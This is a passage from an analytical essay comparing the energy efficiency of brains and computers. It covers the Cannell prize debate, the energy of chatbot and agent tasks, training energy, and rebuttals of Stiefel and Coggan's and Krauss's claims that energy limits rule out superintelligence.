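In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who found the essay impressive but could not judge the physics, offered a reward for checking it. His announcement, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, attracted more than a hundred comments, and the criticism weakened the essay's model of wires more than any other part.

The physicist Steven Byrnes set out the main objection in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). Landauer's limit applies when a system goes from more possible states to fewer. Copying a bit from one tile to another does this, because the two tiles could be 00, 01, 10 or 11 before the copy but only 00 or 11 after it. But a wire on a chip doesn't copy bits from tile to tile. When the voltage at one end of a 0.1 mm wire rises over 0.1 nanoseconds, the voltage along the rest of it rises at the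 same time. No two parts of the wire ever hold different bits, so no bit has to be erased.

Byrnes attributes the real loss to a mismatch of voltages. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal on a wire needs only about 1 millivolt to stand out clearly from the noise. Chip designers use the transistor's voltage for both. Energy grows with the square of the voltage, so wires use about a million times more energy than they need to. Using the textbook formula for a wire's capacitance, Byrnes gets roughly the same loss per millimetre as Cannell does. He thinks the tile model's agreement with real chips is a coincidence.

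Another entrant offered a commercial coaxial cable as a counterexample to Cannell's lower bound. When one watt is fed into 100 metres of this cable, it turns 0.906 watts into heat and can carry about 160 billion bits a second. That is 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 200 times below the bound. The example shows that the bound is not a law of physics, but it doesn't show that chips can do as well, because such a cable couldn't fit on a chip.

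In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Gietelink Oldenziel announced prizes of $150 each for four people: Byrnes, two contributors using the names DaemonicSigil and spxtr, and Ege Erdil, a co-author of the study of CMOS limits. The prizes were for new technical arguments on either side, and the judge called himself a layman, so the result does not show who is right about the physics. His change of mind is still informative, because he had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view. He now considered the tile model "likely invalid", though he still found much of the essay's discussion of design trade-offs sensible.

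Byrnes's argument refutes a supposed law but doesn't solve the engineering problem. To run wires at 1 millivolt, a chip would need billions of microscopic voltage converters or a new kind of switch. Byrnes lists several candidates, including tiny mechanical switches and transistors that work by quantum tunnelling. He believes some are physically sound but isn't "holding [his] breath" for any of them. Cannell's estimate that ordinary CMOS chips are one or two orders of magnitude from their limit is still close to that of Ho and colleagues, who didn't use the tile model.

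### What a synapse computes

Each spike that crosses a synapse moves about 10,000 signalling molecules and thousands of ions, and the cell has to pump them all back. One commenter in the prize debate asked how a process with so many wasteful steps could be anywhere near the thermodynamic limit.

Cannell answered that the steps do more work than they appear to. He argued that a synapse reads a stored number, multiplies it by the incoming signal, passes on the result and adjusts the stored number so that the brain learns. A digital circuit that did all this would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, each using at least an electronvolt. If a synapse does that much, it is reasonable for it to use thousands of ions. He conceded that if it did only the work of a single logic gate, it would be wasteful by many orders of magnitude.

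Even if Cannell is right about synapses, the brain might not be an efficient way to think. Another commenter compared it to a box of gas, which might take 10^15 FLOP per second to simulate but does not do 10^15 FLOP per second of useful work. Similarly, a brain could use close to the least energy possible for what its synapses do, while a different arrangement could do the same thinking with far fewer operations. Cannell regards that as a matter of software, which his essay does not directly address. His argument therefore limits only one of the three factors in effective compute, the number of operations a chip performs per joule.

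### Whether efficiency matters when energy is cheap

Some readers accepted the physics but rejected the conclusion. One compared brains to birds and computers to aircraft. Birds fly far on each calorie, but an airliner burns huge quantities of cheap fuel and carries people from New York to London much faster than any bird could fly there. Its designers didn't have to match a bird's efficiency first. AI may likewise surpass people by using far more energy than a brain can get from food.

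The prices support this view. A commenter in the prize debate pointed out that a machine with a person's abilities and a thousand times the brain's power use would still cost less per hour to power than the minimum wage. It would draw 20 kilowatts, which would cost $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price American industry paid in 2023. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100, which sold for about $30,000, would use about $3,000 worth of electricity in five years.

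Cannell replied that the world produces less than 5 terawatts, which at 20 kilowatts each could run at most 250 million such machines, even if they used all of it. The two sides are describing different stages. Inefficient hardware would do little to stop the first million human-level machines, which would need 20 gigawatts, but it would be a major obstacle to running a billion. Cannell also said that the supply of chips was by far the tighter limit at the time.

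### Ways past the ceiling

A chip might get past the CMOS ceiling by breaking one of the assumptions behind it. One assumption is that memory and logic are separate, so a chip has to spend energy fetching numbers. Graphics chips avoid most of this energy use by multiplying large tables of numbers together, which lets them use each fetched number about a thousand times. Brain-like chips, also called neuromorphic or processing-in-memory chips, do the arithmetic where the numbers are stored. They would save the most energy on tasks that, like the brain's, use each number only once.

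Analogue chips can multiply without digital logic. They store one number as the conductance of a small device and apply the other as a voltage, so the current through the device is their product. Currents that meet on a shared wire add up. A commenter in the prize debate cited a claim that this uses a hundredth of the energy of digital multiplication. The saving depends on low precision, because each extra bit requires about four times as many particles to keep the noise down. Cannell estimates that digital circuits become more energy-efficient at about 8 bits. Neural networks often work with 8 bits or fewer, so analogue chips could suit them.

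Light and superconductors can both carry signals with almost no loss. But the wavelength of light is about a thousand times that of the electrons in a chip, so optical parts are bulky. *Brain Efficiency* describes an optical link that used 5,000 femtojoules per bit, mostly to convert between electricity and light, and beat ordinary wires only beyond about 5 centimetres. This makes light much more useful between chips than within them.

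Superconducting circuits have to be very cold, which also lowers Landauer's limit. At 4 kelvin the limit is 75 times lower than at 300 kelvin. However, even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature, so the minimum energy including cooling is the same as at room temperature. Cold circuits can still save energy, because ordinary chips are so far above the limit, but their total energy use can't fall below the room-temperature limit.

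Only reversible computing could do that. Landauer's limit applies to erasure, and a circuit that keeps enough information to recover its inputs erases nothing. An adder given 3 and 4, for example, could output both the sum, 7, and one of the inputs, 3, which is enough to work out the other. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* recounts that Bennett began studying in 1973 how algorithms could save energy by making more of their steps reversible, and that later work clarified how much extra time and memory this takes. The computer has to store its leftover numbers until it can undo the steps that produced them. Cannell adds that a conventional chip removes small errors each time it erases a bit, while a reversible chip lets them build up until something corrects them, which uses energy.

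The circuit must also avoid losing the energy stored in its charge as heat. In adiabatic switching, which Frank and Edwards describe, the voltage rises and falls gradually, so the charge never drops through a large voltage difference at once. A resonant circuit, which oscillates like a pendulum, recovers most of the energy and reuses it for the next signal. Changing the voltage more slowly reduces the loss, down to a minimum set by leakage.

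Their model of future CMOS transistors gives an improvement of about 400 times over conventional switching at the same low voltage, and up to 2,400 times over the end of the industry roadmap if noise doesn't interfere. Both numbers are preliminary. The group also simulated simple circuits, and in 2020 it finished designing a test chip.

The 2,400-fold figure applies to a reversible chip that runs slowly, on about a hundredth of a watt. A conventional chip of the same size running at 100 watts would use 10,000 times as much power and do about four times as much work. Doing the same work would take about four reversible chips, or one with four layers of circuits, which is easier to build when there is so little heat to remove. Reversible computing would therefore require fewer power stations but more chip manufacturing.

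## Data centres and brains compared on the same work

A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains at 20 watts each, but it also serves many people at once. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, puts one short chatbot answer at 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, a gigawatt is enough for 70 billion answers a day, almost nine for every person on Earth. OpenAI reported a billion ChatGPT messages a day in December 2024, and answering them at 0.34 watt-hours each takes about 14 megawatts. Comparing power alone ignores this difference in output, so a fair comparison has to hold something equal, such as the task.

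### A single reply

A free chatbot uses around 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model, according to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). A 20-watt brain uses as much in 108 seconds, and few people could compose a useful answer in that time. If someone took an hour to write a 300-word answer, their brain would use 20 watt-hours, about 33 times as much as the chatbot.

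Estimates of the energy a chatbot uses for one reply have fallen and moved closer together. An early estimate in 2023 was 3 watt-hours. Google later measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant, and OpenAI's Sam Altman gave 0.34 for an average ChatGPT query without explaining the figure. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, calculated a median of 0.31 for large services.

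Some of the remaining disagreement comes from what people count. Google's figure falls to 0.10 watt-hours if it covers only the chips doing the work, and not the rest of the server, idle machines or cooling. After Bahi adjusted the estimates to a common basis, the five for the standard version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical large service, lay between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours.

These low figures depend on many users sharing the hardware. A chip has to fetch a model's stored numbers from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word), and one fetch can serve many users. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that a server with recent Nvidia chips was 3.2 times as energy-efficient when handling 16 requests a second instead of one. It also found that an agent working through its steps one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server did.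 Serving many users at once therefore reduces the energy used per reply, even though it makes a data centre's total power use look large beside that of one brain.

### Reasoning and agents

The IEA reports that video generation, long reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text reply. An agent is a model that plans a job, uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and works through many steps by itself. The table gives Bahi's energy figures and how long a 20-watt brain would take to use the same amount.

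| Task | Energy | Range | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 | 1 minute |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 | 14 minutes |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 | 6 hours |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 | 7.5 hours |
| One programmer's agents for a day | 2,150 Wh | 1,200–5,900 | 4.5 days |

The agent figures are the weakest, because they come from only two people's logs. One of the two, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, described his logs in *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink. Over eight weeks in 2026, he typed 1,138 prompts into Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. These led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96 per cent of the tokens were earlier material that the agent reread at each step, and only 0.4 per cent were text the model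 wrote. Hausfather's best estimate is that this work used 170 kilowatt-hours, or 150 watt-hours per prompt.

The other logs are Couch's own, from *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), in which he estimated the energy used for each kind of token. He started from an Epoch AI estimate that a query with a very long input takes 40 watt-hours, then divided this between reading and writing in proportion to Anthropic's prices. That gave 1,950 watt-hours per million tokens written, 390 per million read for the first time, and 39 per million read again. Couch calls this "napkin math", and no AI company has published the real numbers. His usage came to about 75 watt-hours per dollar. At that rate, all of Anthropic's customers together would draw 85 megawatts, which supports his figures because a separate estimate puts the total at 80 or more.

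On an average day Hausfather's agents used about 3 kilowatt-hours, while his brain used 0.16 in an eight-hour working day. He did not measure how much work the agents did, so their efficiency can't be compared with his. To match it, they would have had to do as much in a day as he does in about nineteen working days. A review, *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), describes the energy use of agents as "largely unexplored" and suggests measuring energy per successful task.

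Competition mathematics allows the energy use of computers and brains to be compared on the same work. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) measured the energy that graphics chips used while models that anyone can download solved problems from the AIME, an American school contest. Among models that scored above 80 per cent, each correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours. A contestant has three hours to solve fifteen problems, and the brain uses 60 watt-hours in that time. A contestant who solves five problems therefore uses 12 watt-hours per correct answer, which is well within the models' range.

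All these ratios go out of date quickly. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported a 33-fold fall in the energy used by its median prompt between May 2024 and May 2025. Meanwhile, people have been giving AI longer tasks.

### Studies of people and AI at the same job

Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, compared carbon emissions rather than energy. They divided an American's yearly emissions of 15 tonnes by the hours in a year, which gave 1.7 kilograms an hour. At 300 words an hour, Mark Twain's reported speed, a writer would emit 1,400 grams in the time it takes to write a 250-word page. They estimated that a ChatGPT query emits 2.2 grams, mostly its share of the emissions from training, assuming OpenAI retrained the model every month.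 Across two AI systems and writers in the United States and India, they found that AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less per page.

Tomlinson and colleagues estimated that a person producing an illustration causes 310 to 2,900 times the carbon emissions of an AI image generator. They inferred from typical prices and hourly rates that a commercial illustration takes a person 3.2 hours. Midjourney, one of the two image generators they compared, needed at most 40 seconds on a 400-watt chip.

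Writers who hand a page to ChatGPT go on living, eating and heating their homes, so most of the 1,400 grams would be emitted anyway. The query still emits less, but by a smaller margin, because running a laptop while a person writes the page emits 27 grams, twelve times as much as the query. The comparison also assumes that ChatGPT's page is good enough, and it leaves out revision.

Three of the same researchers worked on a second study, which did measure energy. *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) estimated that Llama-3-70B, a medium-sized model from Meta, uses 0.0195 kilowatt-hours to write a 500-word page. A person needs an hour and forty minutes. For the person's energy use, Ren and colleagues counted the electricity that an average American uses at home in that time, 0.85 kilowatt-hours, which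 is 44 times the model's figure. They argue that an employer in effect rents part of someone's life, so everything the person uses during those hours should be counted as part of what the work uses.

That method measures how people live more than how much energy writing takes, though it is a reasonable way to do a country's accounts. An Indian writer's share of home electricity for the same page is a thirteenth of an American's. The next table keeps the model's energy fixed and changes only what counts as the writer's energy. The brain row uses 20 watts, the body row uses 100 watts, and the other rows follow Ren and colleagues.

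| What counts as the writer's energy | kWh per page | Multiple of the model's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Brain alone | 0.033 | 1.7 |
| Home electricity, India | 0.066 | 3.4 |
| Whole body | 0.17 | 9 |
| Home electricity, United States | 0.85 | 44 |
| All energy use, United States | 17 | 860 |

The answer varies 500-fold even though the writer and the machine stay the same. The model still uses less energy in every row. Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, used about an eightieth of Llama's energy, though its page may not have been as good.

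Cheung, Kaul and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite result for programming in *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development*. Using 12 problems from the contest site Codeforces, they found that working with GPT-4 had about 33 times the carbon footprint of coding by hand. But they counted only a 4-watt laptop for the programmer, with no brain or body, while a share of GPT-4's training made up 80 per cent of the energy they assumed for each query. Adding a 20-watt brain would raise the programmer's side sixfold and cut the ratio to between five and six. The programmer's education isn't counted either, and leaving out the model's training to match would bring the ratio close to one. This rough correction ignores the brain of whoever directs GPT-4.

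Writing a program may also use less energy than running it for years. *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 18 studies, eight of which reported that AI-written code was no more energy-efficient than human code. An agent that uses less energy than a person to write a program could lose that saving if its code takes more energy to run.

### Fifty physics problems

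These studies provide little evidence about difficult intellectual work, which matters most for an intelligence explosion. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with an answer that a program could check. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and a computer, solved 49. Several of those 49 answers seemed wrong at first, but in each case the error turned out to be in the specialist's solution.

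The 50 problems cost $116.28, or $2.33 each. If that price covers the electricity, the machine used at most $2.33 worth of electricity per problem. Rounded up to $3, that would buy 30 kilowatt-hours at 10 cents each. An expert's brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours in eight hours, so the machine could have used up to about 190 times as much energy per problem.

The true figure is probably far lower, because the price also covers chips, buildings and staff. Chandra and colleagues published the number of tokens each agent used. Using Couch's energy figures per token, GPT-6 Astra used about 85 watt-hours a problem; using his figure of 75 watt-hours per dollar, it used about 175. The expert's brain used 160, which is between the two estimates. Couch derived his figures for other models, so they could be several times too high or too low, but the machine and the brain appear to be in the same range.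 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the problems and used many more tokens. By the same per-token figures, it used about 520 watt-hours a problem, which is what an expert's brain uses in 26 hours.

The figure for the expert excludes the rest of the body and the office. However, specialists had already done part of the physics by choosing a solvable problem and stating it exactly. The problems mostly involve applying known methods to new cases, and Chandra and colleagues think current agents are poor at choosing what to work on.

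Longer and more open-ended work costs more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which sets agents whole research tasks, GPT-6 Astra cost $27 a task on average. At Couch's rate of energy per dollar, that is 2 kilowatt-hours, or what a brain uses in nearly thirteen working days. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the same model one attempt at each of 68 open mathematical conjectures. It resolved two, and most of its failed attempts cost between $545 and $572. The failures cost about $18,000 per success and used perhaps 1.4 megawatt-hours per success, as much as a brain uses in eight years. Mathematicians had also failed to resolve these conjectures, and nobody has added up the energy they used.

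### Training a model and raising a person

A brain that draws 20 watts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about as much as 370 brains use in 20 years.

Recent models take far more energy to train. Ostrovsky compares the final training run of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, to a year's energy for a town of 4,000 Americans. This must mean all the energy they use, because their home electricity would come to only 18 gigawatt-hours, and the 10^26 operations of a typical recent training run would take 20 gigawatt-hours even on H100 chips at their full rated efficiency. Ren and colleagues put total energy use at 88,200 kilowatt-hours per person, so the town would use about 350 gigawatt-hours, enough to power 100,000 brains from birth to age 20.

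The gap narrows if the comparison counts more than the brain's energy. A whole body at 100 watts uses 17.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, which reduces the ratio to 20,000. Counting the energy used by schools, homes and transport reduces it much further. Training Grok 4 took as much energy as 4,000 Americans use in a year, which is the same as 200 Americans over a 20-year upbringing.

The energy used by evolution is harder to estimate. A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped, so childhood is only the last stage of its training. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If their brains ran for 20 years each on average, they used 350,000 terawatt-hours, a million times as much as Grok 4's final run, not counting any earlier animals. It would be wrong to count all of that energy on the human side, because language models also inherit some of evolution's results when they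 learn from text that evolved brains wrote.

Developers also use energy before the final training run, when they train many experimental models and abandon most of them. Ostrovsky reports that final runs account for less than a quarter of the computing that three AI companies use for research and development. If the same is true of xAI, developing Grok 4 took at least 1.4 terawatt-hours, as much energy as 400,000 human brains use by the age of 20.

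Copying gives computers a large advantage in training energy. Every person has to learn from the beginning, but a company can train a model once and run as many copies as its chips allow. If Grok 4 did the work of more than 400,000 people, its training would use less energy per worker than a brain's does. The threshold is higher over a whole career, because a person may work for 40 years, while companies replace their models within a year or so. Forty rounds of training on this scale would use as much energy as training 16 million brains, though each new model would presumably be better than the last. Sixteen million is still less than 2 per cent of the billion people who used ChatGPT every week in June 2026.

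Machines can also learn faster than brains. Sandberg notes in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that a program can learn to recognise objects in an afternoon, many months faster than a baby, although it learns nothing else. In an intelligence explosion, this speed could matter more than energy use, since a new generation of models takes months to train, compared with decades for scientists.

### All brains and all data centres

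Eight billion human brains at 20 watts each draw 160 gigawatts, or about 1,400 terawatt-hours a year. The world's data centres used about a third as much electricity in 2025, mostly for computing other than AI. Ostrovsky estimates the power for AI at tens of gigawatts in mid-2026.

These totals don't measure how much thinking data centres or brains do. Suppose 10 gigawatts reach chips that perform 10^13 FLOP per joule. The chips could do 10^23 FLOP per second, which matches the computation of 100 million brains if one brain needs 10^15 FLOP per second. At the ends of Carlsmith's main range, 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second per brain, the same chips would match 10 billion brains or 1 million.

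Widespread use of agents could quickly narrow the gap between the total power drawn by data centres and by human brains. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each asked for twenty short answers and ten agent tasks a day, serving them would take 63 gigawatts, compared with the 20 gigawatts their brains draw. That is about the average draw expected for all data centres in 2026.

The right comparison depends on the question. A grid operator needs to know that a data centre draws a gigawatt, because all of that power has to reach one site. Energy per task determines how many AI workers a given supply can support. At The Climate Brink's figure of 3 kilowatt-hours for a heavy day of agent use, a gigawatt would support eight million people working that way. Training energy is the electricity a developer must find before it has a better model to copy. The world totals show how large AI's demand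 has become relative to that of human thought, but not which is more efficient.

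## The argument that energy rules out superintelligence

The most detailed argument that energy rules out superintelligence is based on an estimated power requirement of 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about a fiftieth of the sun's total output. With present chips and a mid-range estimate of how much the brain computes, the same equation gives about 6 × 10^12 watts, roughly a trillion times less. That is more than the world's electricity supply, but it is the power needed to outperform all of humanity at once, and outperforming one person would take about 700 watts.

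### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reason that a superintelligence would have to do more computing than the people it surpassed, on hardware far less efficient than their brains. They express this as a product of four numbers:

power of a superintelligence = E × f × G × s

E is the power of one brain, which they put at 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same work, which they put at 2.7 × 10^13. G is the number of people the machine has to outdo, which they set at 8 billion, the world population in 2022. The last factor, s, is the margin of superiority. They choose 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and writers often suppose that a superintelligence would surpass people as people surpass great apes.

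Multiplying these gives 7.8 × 10^24 watts. If the machine has to outdo only one person, G is 1 and the result is 9.7 × 10^14 watts, or 970 terawatts. American power stations had a capacity of about 1.2 terawatts in February 2022, so even the smaller figure is about 800 times what the United States could generate.

Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to put in their own values, but expect any reasonable values to give an energy demand orders of magnitude above that of a large industrial country. They do not think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and suggest that a machine made of organic molecules might achieve it. In a preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, they wrote that the energy use of present chips "will prevent" superintelligence. In the published version, they call that energy use a "significant if not insurmountable barrier".

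The brain's 12 watts has no effect on the result, because f is the power of a computer divided by the power of a brain, and the equation then multiplies f by the power of a brain. If the brain used 100 watts, f would be proportionally smaller and the result would be the same. E × f is the power a computer needs to match one brain, so the argument depends on how that power was estimated.

### The Blue Brain simulation

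Their estimate comes from the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, a Swiss university, which has been building a detailed simulation of the molecules, cells and circuits in a mouse brain. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so Stiefel and Coggan multiply 270 kilowatts by 10,000 and get 2.7 gigawatts.

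They then say that the brain is 9 × 10^8 times as efficient as the computer. But 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of their figure. Finally, they multiply by 3 × 10^4, because the computer took eight hours, about 30,000 times as long as the one second it simulated. This step is sound, since comparing watts alone would ignore how long the computer took.

Working in joules confirms the mistake. A computer drawing 2.7 gigawatts for eight hours uses 7.8 × 10^13 joules, and a brain uses 12 joules in a second, so f should be 6.5 × 10^12. The paper's figure is about four times too high by its own method. Even with the corrected value, the single-brain machine would still need 230 terawatts.

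The age of the hardware matters more. The simulation ran at 1,460 teraFLOPS (1.46 × 10^15 FLOP per second) on 270 kilowatts, or 5.4 × 10^9 FLOP per joule. Davidson and colleagues give a figure nearly 2,000 times higher for chips in 2025. Part of that gain comes from doing arithmetic with fewer digits, which suits neural networks but may not suit a detailed simulation of cells.

Stiefel and Coggan regard their f as a lower bound. The simulation leaves out many processes that might carry information, including changes in synapse strength and much of the chemistry inside cells. The brain also uses some of its 12 watts for upkeep, so less than 12 watts goes to computing.

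### Whether equal intelligence needs equal computation

The argument requires that the measurement of Blue Brain be accurate and that a machine as intelligent as a person do as much computing as a simulation of that person's neurons. Stiefel and Coggan compare the second requirement to pulling a cart. A car and an ox are very different, but they must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance.

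The comparison with pulling a cart counts against the argument. On a level road, nearly all the work of pulling a cart goes into overcoming friction, so better wheels or a smoother road reduce the work needed. A better algorithm can likewise get the same result with less computation.

Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items. A computer does this in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. Even if a 150-watt laptop processor took a whole millisecond, it would use only 0.15 joules. Producing the same sorted list by simulating the person's brain for that hour, at the Blue Brain rate, would take 78 terawatt-hours, about a sixth of what all the world's data centres used in 2025.

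Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but maintain that it must do the same amount of computation. A single neuron responds to its inputs in complicated ways, and they think the simple units in artificial neural networks "will certainly not suffice". They also reject clever algorithms as a solution, arguing that these are not robust, flexible or adaptable and so are not truly intelligent. They do not count an AI's success in a limited field, such as writing text, as evidence against their argument.

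They accept that leaving out the biological detail might cut the power needed by a factor of 1,000, but say this would reduce the problem without solving it. For a single brain, though, that saving would nearly solve it. Their estimate would fall from 970 terawatts to 0.97, which is less than the capacity of American power stations, and correcting their division lowers it to 0.23. Their concession therefore contradicts their claim that any reasonable assumptions would put the demand far beyond an industrial country's supply.

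Thermodynamics gives another reason to doubt that the simulation measures the brain's own computing. At its stated speed, a simulation of a whole human brain would perform 4 × 10^23 operations for each second of thought. By Landauer's limit, a brain running on 12 watts can erase at most 4 × 10^21 bits in that second. Unless the brain computes almost without erasing bits, at least 99 per cent of the simulation's operations must go into reproducing the physics of cells rather than steps in the brain's own computation.

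I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that the brain may perform far more binary operations than a computer "made of reliable components" would need (quoted in *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity*, 2020). Neurons sometimes fail or die, so the brain has to do some of its work redundantly. Kokotajlo gives a more general reply in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, arguing that evolution tends to produce complex and efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work almost as well or better. On this view, the intricacy of a synapse is almost no evidence that an intelligent machine needs anything like it.

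Much of the chemistry inside neurons may still contribute to thought. If it does, a computer may need far more than the 10^15 FLOP per second that Carlsmith considers probably enough. The equation can show how much difference that would make.

### The equation with present chips

At 10^13 FLOP per joule, a computer needs 100 watts to perform 10^15 FLOP per second. The servers, cooling and idle machines around the chips also use power. Google's figures for its Gemini assistant, with and without these extras, suggest multiplying the 100 watts by 2.4. Matching one brain would then take 240 watts, which lowers f from 27 trillion to 20. A machine with three times the computing power of one brain would draw 720 watts, and one with three times that of all humanity would draw 5.8 terawatts.

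| Assumption | Three times one brain | Three times 8 billion brains |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 970 TW | 7.8 trillion TW |
| Division corrected | 230 TW | 1.9 trillion TW |
| Corrected, with the thousandfold saving | 0.23 TW | 1.9 billion TW |
| Present chips, 10^21 FLOP/s per brain | 720 MW | 5.8 million TW |
| Present chips, 10^17 FLOP/s per brain | 72 kW | 580 TW |
| Present chips, 10^15 FLOP/s per brain | 720 W | 5.8 TW |
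| Present chips, 10^13 FLOP/s per brain | 7 W | 0.06 TW |

Even if matching a brain takes 10^21 FLOP per second, which Carlsmith thinks is very probably enough, a one-gigawatt data centre could hold a machine with three times one person's computing power. Matching the brain's memory as well would raise the figures in the lower rows considerably, but even the 1 to 10 megawatts per brain estimated earlier for V100 chips is a small part of such a data centre's power. All these figures assume that somebody has written software that uses the hardware as well as a brain uses its neurons.

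Energy does become a serious obstacle at the scale of all humanity. *Energetics of the brain and AI* puts world electricity generation in about 2015 at above 22,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 2.5 terawatts. Generation now averages around 3.5 terawatts, so the 5.8 terawatts in the table would be more than one and a half times the world's supply. But that figure assumes present chips. Chips at the estimated ceiling for CMOS would be about 120 times as efficient as those of 2025, and the same machine would need about 50 gigawatts, slightly less than the world's data centres drew on average in 2025.

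It is also unclear why a superintelligence should have to outdo 8 billion people at once, since many of them are asleep at any moment and some are babies. Stiefel and Coggan say that ten people working together do not produce ten times the output of one, but still multiply by the full population.

Other definitions of superintelligence would take much less energy to meet. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to finish at least ten times as fast. Matching 50,000 experts at ten times their speed would take 120 megawatts at 240 watts per brain, or 12 gigawatts if a brain needs 10^17 FLOP per second. Twelve gigawatts is a very large amount of power, but much less than a country the size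 of the United States uses. An intelligence explosion might need less, since the machines would have to outdo only the people who design AI.

### Krauss's ten terawatts

The physicist Lawrence Krauss had made a shorter version of the argument eight years earlier, in *What, Me Worry?* (2015). He wrote that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of all the power humanity used. The brain uses about 10 watts, a trillionth as much. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at one doubling every three years. He expected no other obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine.

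Krauss didn't explain where the 10 terawatts came from, so Sandberg calculated how many operations per second the figure implied. The average computer of the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation, so a brain would have to perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second. Sandberg found only one comparable published estimate, which counted parts as small as individual protein molecules as computing elements. He also pointed out that a graphics chip could already transcribe speech fairly well. Speech recognition is a small part of what a brain does, but on Krauss's figures the chip would have had only a hundred-billionth of a brain's capacity.

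Krauss's choice of hardware also inflated the number. A good graphics chip in 2015, the Nvidia Titan X, used 0.04 nanojoules per operation. On such chips the same brain would have needed 16 gigawatts instead of 10 terawatts. On the chips of 2025 it would need 40 megawatts, or about 100 with cooling and other overheads, so a one-gigawatt data centre could run ten of them. If Sandberg's reconstruction is right, the drop from 10 terawatts to 40 megawatts covers about 18 of Krauss's 40 doublings, and about half of those 18 come from using a good chip of 2015 instead of an average computer. Matching the brain's efficiency would take the other 22 doublings, but a machine can run in a data centre long before then.

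Krauss was closer than Sandberg to the truth about how fast computers' energy efficiency improves. Sandberg objected that efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, but a later study of CMOS by Ho and colleagues found a doubling time of 2.7 years since 2000. Krauss was also right that 40 doublings would require a different kind of computer, because CMOS probably has fewer than ten left.

Sandberg, however, rejects the whole method and calls it "a mistake" to assume that a person and a machine need the same energy for the same mental task. He tried to calculate a minimum from the information that neurons lose as they fire. In a simple model, a neuron loses about one bit per spike, or 10^11 bits a second for a whole brain. Erasing that many bits at Landauer's limit takes less than a billionth of a watt. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, and it is more than twenty orders of magnitude below the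 power that Stiefel and Coggan assign to one brain. Physics alone therefore barely constrains how much energy thinking requires.

The comparison remains popular. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article, notes that the brain uses a millionth of the power of the world's largest supercomputer, which "does not yet approximate human intelligence". The ratio is correct, but the supercomputer may fall short because of its software, so the ratio can't show how much power a well-programmed machine would need.

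### Energy costs and diminishing returns

The pseudonymous forum writer hippke (2020) made a more modest argument in *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, that energy would slow AI down without ruling anything out. Hippke calculated that switching a transistor took about 1,175 times Landauer's minimum energy, so efficiency, which had improved by 15 orders of magnitude in eight decades, could improve by only three more. A computation that cost $1,000 in energy might one day cost $1, but never less on conventional hardware. That would let developers train models perhaps a thousand times larger than GPT-3, which hippke guessed would be enough for GPT-4 and maybe GPT-5. After that, progress would depend on better algorithms or an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Hippke expected chips to reach the limit in about 20 years, or 10 if losses in wires and other parts were included.

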